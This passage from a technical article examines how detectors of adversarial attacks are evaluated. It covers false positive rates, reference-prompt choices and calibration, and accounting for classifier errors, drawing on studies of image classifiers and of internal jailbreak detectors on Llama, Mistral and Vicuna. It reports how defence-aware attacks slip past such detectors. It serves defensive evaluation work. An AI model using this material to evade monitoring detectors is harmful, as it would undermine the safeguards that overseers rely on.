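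Sampling error plays a larger part in MTK's result on Llama-2, where the detector catches 11.4% of SAA attacks at a realised false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. These false positive rates correspond to 27 and 38 flagged prompts out of 500 ordinary ones, a difference that chance could produce between two samples of that size.

At a nominal 1% false positive rate, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK averaged 17.4% on Llama-3 and 36.9% on Vicuna, although its AUROC was higher on Llama-3. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the realised false positive rates were 0.6% on Llama-3 (three of 500 prompts) and 2.0% on Vicuna (ten of 500), though their confidence intervals overlap.

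*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a similar drop in performance at strict thresholds and attributes it largely to poor calibration of the scores rather than poor ranking, though it included no dedicated calibration study. Poor calibration can explain why a fixed threshold such as 0.5 works badly, but not why the detection rate is low at a threshold that actually gives a 1% false positive rate, because the detection rate there depends only on the order of the scores. If a detector catches few attacks at that threshold, the most suspicious 1% of ordinary inputs must score higher than most of the attacks.

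These are all true positive rates, so they don't give an undetected rate. Tehabsim and colleagues left judges' verdicts out of their main results because only three of 40 replies that the HarmBench judge had marked as harmful met a stricter standard in a manual check. They also didn't test defence-aware attacks, which could lower the detection rates further.

### How reference prompts change the curve

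Changing the calibration data shifts a detector's threshold, which moves it along its curve, while changing the reference prompts alters the scores and therefore the curve itself. When the researchers redrew only MTK's reference prompts and kept the test prompts fixed, the share of SAA attacks it detected on Mistral ranged from none to all.

MTK's released random seed was also favourable. Across 50 runs with different seeds, it had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. The table's 100% for SAA on Mistral comes from the released seed, while the median over the 50 runs was 30.3%. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen. An interval based only on resampled test prompts would leave out this variation between seeds.

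They also replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA attacks and then reset the threshold to 5%. The figures are averages over three sets of reference prompts.

| Model | SAA attacks caught, before and after | Other attacks caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0%, 70.6% | 61.0%, 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2%, 100% | 78.5%, 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8%, 32.4% | 47.2%, 9.5% |
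| Vicuna | 1.1%, 100% | 56.3%, 49.2% |

Replacing the same 200 examples with ordinary malicious prompts left SAA detection near zero on Llama-3 and Vicuna, so the improvement there came from the examples' resemblance to SAA. But the SAA-like examples worsened detection of other attack families on every model, and on Mistral they made every result worse. A designer who adds examples of the latest attack needs to measure the curves for all the other attacks again.

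### What to publish with a curve

Tehabsim and colleagues ask for the source of the calibration data, the realised false positive rate on traffic like that in use, and results for each attack family at stated false positive rates. For detectors with reference data, they also want results from several draws. An undetected-rate curve needs a few more details:

- **Sample sizes:** the number of ordinary inputs, attempted attacks and successful attacks, and the number of different images or requests behind the attacks.
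- **The threshold:** which data set it, how many inputs there were, and the nominal rate.
- **Intervals:** a band for the curve or intervals at the operating points discussed, with a paired interval for any claim that one detector beats another.
- **Ordinary traffic:** where the inputs came from, who wrote them, and what the researchers filtered out.

Reporting this takes little space, as an invented example shows: "We set the threshold at the 99th percentile of 10,000 customer messages from March. The detector flagged 65 of 5,000 messages from April (1.3%, interval 1.0% to 1.7%). Of 1,000 attacks, each with a different request, 300 succeeded without being flagged (30%, interval 27% to 33%)." The plot should also mark where the left end of the curve becomes unreliable. With 5,000 ordinary inputs, a false positive rate of 0.1% means only five flagged messages. Drawing the curve as a dashed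 line below about 0.2%, or ten messages, would warn readers not to choose a detector based on that part.

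## Counting the classifier's own mistakes

The false positive rate, plotted on the horizontal axis of an undetected-rate curve, excludes ordinary inputs that the detector passes and the classifier then labels wrongly. Two systems can therefore have the same curve even though one gives its users far more wrong answers. A larger sample makes the curve more precise but doesn't add these mistakes to it.

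### Two systems with the same curve

Suppose systems J and K use the same detector, which examines only the image. J's classifier labels 95% of ordinary images correctly, and K's labels 80% correctly. An attacker sends the same altered images to both systems and fools both classifiers every time. The detector gives each image the same score in both systems, so the two undetected-rate curves are identical at every threshold.

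At one threshold, both systems have a false positive rate of 5% and an undetected rate of 30%. If the detector flags correctly and wrongly labelled images equally often, 10,000 ordinary images divide as follows.

| Outcome | System J | System K |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, not flagged | 9,025 | 7,600 |
| Correct label, flagged | 475 | 400 |
| Wrong label, not flagged | 475 | 1,900 |
| Wrong label, flagged | 25 | 100 |

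Each system flags 500 images, but K gives four times as many unflagged wrong answers as J. If a million inputs arrive and one in a thousand is an attack, 300 attacks succeed undetected against either system. J gives about 47,000 wrong answers on ordinary inputs, and K about 190,000. One successful attack may do much more harm than one accidental error, because an attacker chooses mistakes that help him. Even so, J is clearly the better system.

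The false positive rate also counts a flag the same way whether it withholds a right answer from the user or a wrong one. A different detector might place all 500 flags on images that K mislabels. The false positive rate would still be 5%, but K would give 8,000 correct answers and 1,500 wrong ones.

Some of these mistakes can appear on the vertical axis, depending on how researchers count attacks. In an untargeted test on every image, the worst-case undetected rate includes unaltered images that the system accepts and mislabels, so K's rate can't be below 19% at this threshold. A test on only the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack excludes these mistakes.

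### Success on ordinary inputs and failure under attack

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot (2018), in *Evaluation Methodology for Attacks Against Confidence Thresholding Models*, proposed a trade-off curve that includes the classifier's mistakes. It is for systems that decline to answer when the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives its chosen label, is too low. The curve plots success on ordinary inputs against failure on adversarial ones as the confidence threshold changes:

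success rate = ordinary inputs labelled correctly and accepted / all ordinary inputs

failure rate = attack inputs labelled wrongly and accepted / all attack inputs

The failure rate is the untargeted undetected rate, so this curve differs from an undetected-rate curve in its other axis, which shows the success rate instead of the false-positive rate. At a failure rate of 30%, J's success rate is 90.25% and K's is 76%, so their curves are now clearly separated. When the threshold is loose enough to accept everything, each success rate equals the classifier's ordinary accuracy, which is 95% for J and 80% for K.

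An attack on such a system has to produce confident mistakes, because the system rejects uncertain ones. Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot therefore tested with targeted attacks that maximise the classifier's confidence in a wrong label.

The success rate has a weakness of its own, which is that it treats a refusal and a wrong answer on an ordinary input as equally bad. A system that answers 90% of ordinary inputs correctly might refuse the other 10% or mislabel them all, and the curve would be the same. Reporting the false positive rate as well solves this, because

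unflagged errors on ordinary inputs = 1 − false positive rate − success rate

For J this is 100% − 5% − 90.25% = 4.75%, which matches the 475 images in the table. Researchers only need to record whether the classifier classified each ordinary input correctly, next to the score they already have.

### Robust error after rejection

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) combined the classifier's mistakes and the attacker's successes in one error rate. They were testing a training method that lowers a classifier's confidence on altered images, so that low confidence can be used to detect attacks.

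Standard adversarial training shows the network altered images and teaches it to give the correct label with high confidence. Stutz and colleagues instead teach it to spread its confidence more evenly over all the labels as the alteration gets larger. The weight on the correct label is

λ = (1 − size of the alteration / ε)^10

and the rest is divided equally among all the labels. At a tenth of the perturbation bound λ is about 0.35, and at half the bound it is about 0.001, so the network should then have almost no preference.

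They set the confidence threshold so that the system rejects at most 1% of the ordinary images that the classifier labels correctly. Rejecting an image that the classifier gets wrong doesn't use up any of this allowance. The error rate, which they call the confidence-thresholded robust test error, is then

robust error = images with an accepted, wrongly labelled version / images with any accepted version

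where a "version" is the original image or any alteration within the bound. A classifier that mislabels the original and accepts it has already failed on that image, so the measure includes ordinary mistakes.

The robust error has the same numerator as the worst-case undetected rate, but its denominator leaves out images that the system rejects in every version. At strict thresholds, the robust error can therefore rise while the undetected rate falls. Suppose a system is tested on 1,000 images. At one threshold it rejects every version of 100 images and accepts a wrongly labelled version of 270, so the undetected rate is 27% and the robust error is 270/900 = 30%. At a stricter threshold it rejects every version of 700 and accepts a wrongly labelled version of 120, so the undetected rate falls to 12% but the robust error rises to 120/300 = 40%. The effect should usually be much smaller at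 the lenient threshold that Stutz and colleagues used, since nearly all correctly labelled originals still pass.

To estimate the worst case, Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and kept, for each image, the successful alteration with the highest confidence. The results below are for SVHN.

| Training method | Strongest single run | Worst case for each image |
|---|---|---|
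| Standard adversarial training | 52.1% | 56.0% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 23.6% | 39.1% |

Reporting only the strongest single run against each system would have overstated the new method's lead as 28.5 points. Using the worst-case attack for each image reduced the lead to 16.9 points, because different runs succeeded on different images, particularly against the new method.

The CIFAR-10 results show how much the classifier's own mistakes matter. The max-norm attack, unlike the Euclidean attack, is of the kind used in adversarial training. All figures are error rates.

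| Training method | Ordinary images, no rejection | Ordinary images, after rejection | Max-norm attack | Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 8.3% | 7.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 16.6% | 15.5% | 62.7% | 98.4% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 10.1% | 6.7% | 68.4% | 52.2% |

Standard adversarial training did better against the kind of attack used in training, but it also doubled the error rate on ordinary images. When Stutz and colleagues counted only attacks on images that the classifier had labelled correctly, its rate under the max-norm attack was 47.6% instead of 62.7%. Leaving out the classifier's mistakes made this method look about 15 points better. The difference was smaller for their own method, which made fewer such mistakes and rejected about a third of them.

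TRADES, another form of adversarial training, did better than the new method under the max-norm attack, with a robust error of 43.5%, although it used a much larger network. A low error rate on ordinary images does not guarantee a low robust error either. Two earlier detectors shared a classifier with an error rate of only 6.4% on ordinary images, but their robust errors under the same attack were 94.1% and 99.0%.

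### System accuracy at a fixed false positive rate

*A Few Large Shifts* reports the two kinds of accuracy separately, each at several false positive rates. Its detector looks for inconsistencies between a classifier's layers. Small networks trained on ordinary images reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the last layer's output, and an image is suspicious if the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. A second test slightly transforms the image and checks whether the classifier's answer changes more than its internal features do.

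Clean system accuracy is the share of ordinary images that the classifier labels correctly and the detector doesn't flag. Robust system accuracy is the share of attacked images that are either flagged or correctly labelled, so it equals one minus the undetected rate. The figures below are from the 2026 journal version of *A Few Large Shifts* and are for CIFAR-10 images, with FGSM attacks bounded by 8/255. The unflagged errors on ordinary images are calculated with the formula above, assuming the stated false positive rates are exact.

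| FPR | TPR | Clean system accuracy | Unflagged errors, ordinary images | Undetected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.84% | 88.71% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 94.13% | 84.52% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 99.21% | 71.60% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 99.94% | 48.80% | 1.2% | 0.04% |

Without the detector, the classifier labelled 92.49% of ordinary images correctly. At a false positive rate of 5%, this fell by 3.8 points rather than 5, because the classifier would have mislabelled some of the flagged images anyway. The detector flagged about 16% of mislabelled ordinary images and 4% of correctly labelled ones, so it was also fairly useful for finding accidental mistakes.

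At false positive rates of 10% and above, an ordinary image was more likely than an attacked one to produce an unflagged wrong answer. Lowering the threshold further would do little for a user who mainly wants correct answers. At a false positive rate of 50%, the system would catch nearly every FGSM attack but give a correct answer on fewer than half of ordinary images.

In the FGSM tests, the attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know about the detector. *A Few Large Shifts* also tested a defence-aware form of PGD. With the same bound and a false positive rate of 5%, robust system accuracy was 21% to 23%, so more than three quarters of the attacks succeeded undetected. Even at a false positive rate of 50%, at least a quarter did. The FGSM table is therefore useful for seeing how many correct answers are lost at each false positive rate, but it is poor evidence of security.

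With an adversarially trained classifier, robust system accuracy under the defence-aware attack rose to about 93% at a false positive rate of 5%. But this test included only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, so the 93% does not account for its mistakes on ordinary images. The results of Stutz and colleagues show that adversarial training can double the number of these mistakes.

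One of the paper's AUROCs is also inconsistent with its operating points. Under AutoAttack, the detector's true positive rate was 88.86% at a false positive rate of 5% and 93.87% at 50%. Even if it had caught every attack at higher false positive rates, its AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.96. The paper's main comparison gives 0.9999 for the same detector, network and perturbation bound, so the two results can't come from the same set of scores.

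*A Few Large Shifts* combines the two accuracies into one. If p is the share of inputs that are attacks, C the clean system accuracy and R the robust system accuracy, then

overall accuracy = (1 − p) × C + p × R

For a defender who doesn't know p, the paper suggests choosing the threshold with the highest product C × R, because overall accuracy is always at least that product. For FGSM, this selects a false positive rate of 10%. But overall accuracy is also always at least the smaller of C and R, which is a tighter guarantee. In the results used for this choice, the smaller accuracy is 88.5% at a false positive rate of 5% and 84.6% at 10%, so 5% is the safer choice. A rate of 10% gives higher overall accuracy than 5% only if more than about 41% of inputs are attacks.

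Overall accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. If fewer than about 1.5% of inputs were FGSM attacks, the classifier would score higher with no detector than with one set to a 1% false positive rate. Leaving out the detector would be right only if a successful attack did no more harm than refusing to label an ordinary photograph.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr's 2021 result, which converts a claim about detection into one about classification, also requires counting ordinary mistakes. It applies to a classifier and detector combined into one system. The system fails on an image if it rejects or mislabels the original, or if it accepts and mislabels any alteration within distance ε. Counting rejected originals as failures prevents a system from looking robust by rejecting everything. Let α be the share of images on which the system rejects or mislabels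 the original, and β the share on which it fails. Tramèr proved that one can build a classifier with no reject option that has an error rate of at most α on ordinary images and at most β under attack at distance ε/2.

As described earlier, the new classifier gives a rejected input the label of an accepted input within ε/2, or a random label if there is no such input. It needs a random label only if the system also rejects the original image, which already counts as a failure. The earlier argument shows that the new classifier is right on every image where the system doesn't fail, so its error rate under attack is at most β. On ordinary images, it repeats every correct answer the system gives, so its error rate there is at most α.

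The distance is halved because the search must reach the original image without going more than ε away from it. Suppose ε is 8 and the original image is at 0 on a number line. If the attacker moves it to 4, a search over a distance of 4 covers 0 to 8, which includes the original and stays within the range where the system gives no wrong labels. If the attacker could move it to 6, the same search would cover 2 to 10, so it would miss the original and might find a wrong label beyond 8. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

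The proof works for any distance, such as the max-norm or Euclidean distance, that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The result doesn't cover patch attacks, because the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjoining pixels changed, violates this inequality. The proof assumes that the system always treats the same input the same way, but Tramèr notes that it can be extended to systems that use randomness.

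Similarly, in the other direction, a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a system that rejects an input whenever the classifier gives a different label to anything within ε/2 of it. If this system accepts a wrongly labelled input within ε of x, then the point halfway between them has the same wrong label and lies within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust there. The system can also reject ordinary inputs that the classifier labels correctly. If the classifier is right about 79% of images under attack, the system would answer only about 79% of ordinary images correctly, even if the classifier alone did much better on them.

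### Checking curves that look too good

Most papers don't report β, but it is possible to calculate an upper limit for it from rates they do report:

β ≤ false positive rate + miss rate + classifier's error rate on ordinary images

The sum may count some images twice, so the system may do better than this limit suggests. The separate term for the classifier's errors is unnecessary if the undetected rate is untargeted and measured on every image, and the attacker may also leave images unchanged. The term is still needed if a test covers only images that the classifier labelled correctly. Each point on a curve gives a limit, and the lowest limit is the most informative.

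For example, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) claimed a miss rate of at most 19% at a false positive rate of at most 20%, for CIFAR-10 attacks that took the detector into account and had a Euclidean bound of 4. Their classifier also mislabelled 5% of ordinary images. These three rates add up to at most 44%, which implies that a classifier could be right at least 56% of the time at a bound of 2. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of was right 10% of the time. The attacks Raghuram and colleagues used were probably still far from the worst case.

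Here are five of Tramèr's results for published detectors, including one for a detector by Yu and colleagues (2019).

| Detector | Images | Accuracy implied by the claim | Best classifier at the same distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | at least 76% | 30% |
| *Feature Squeezing* | ImageNet | at least 67% | 54% |
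| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | at least 7% | 5% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | at least 66% | 79% |

Tramèr says that 12 of the 14 detectors' claims imply classifiers far better than the best one available. This is true of most of the 12, but the classifier implied by Yu and colleagues' claim is only two points better. A gap that small could be a modest improvement rather than a sign of a weak attack.

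The statistical test of Roth and colleagues is one of the two detectors that passed, yet Hosseini and colleagues got nearly all of their attacks past it. Passing the check is therefore very weak evidence that a detector works. Failing it is a reason to doubt that the attacks used to measure the curve were close to the worst case, but the curve may still be correct, since the detector may really have caught those attacks.

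The same check applies to the layer-inconsistency detector. Under standard PGD with a bound of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, its clean system accuracy was 88.70% and its robust system accuracy was 99.27%. The system therefore failed on 11.30% of original images and 0.73% of attacked ones, so at most about 12% of images failed in either version. If standard PGD were the worst case, the resulting classifier would be right about 88% of the time at 4/255, compared with 79% for the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison. This gap is a good reason to expect that a stronger attack exists, and the defence-aware attack in the detector's own paper is indeed stronger.

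The main objection to the check is that the implied classifier is too slow to use, and a slow classifier might be much more robust than any practical one. Tramèr can't rule this out, but he argues that the main obstacle to robust classification seems to be a lack of training data, not computing power. Adversarial training can already make a network label every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack, but the network does much worse on new images. The construction uses the existing detector and no additional training data, so by this argument a large gain in robustness would still be surprising.

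The argument is weaker for systems with mathematical guarantees, because with unlimited computing time one could certify any robust classifier by checking every possible alteration. Even so, published results for these systems closely fit the predicted factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.
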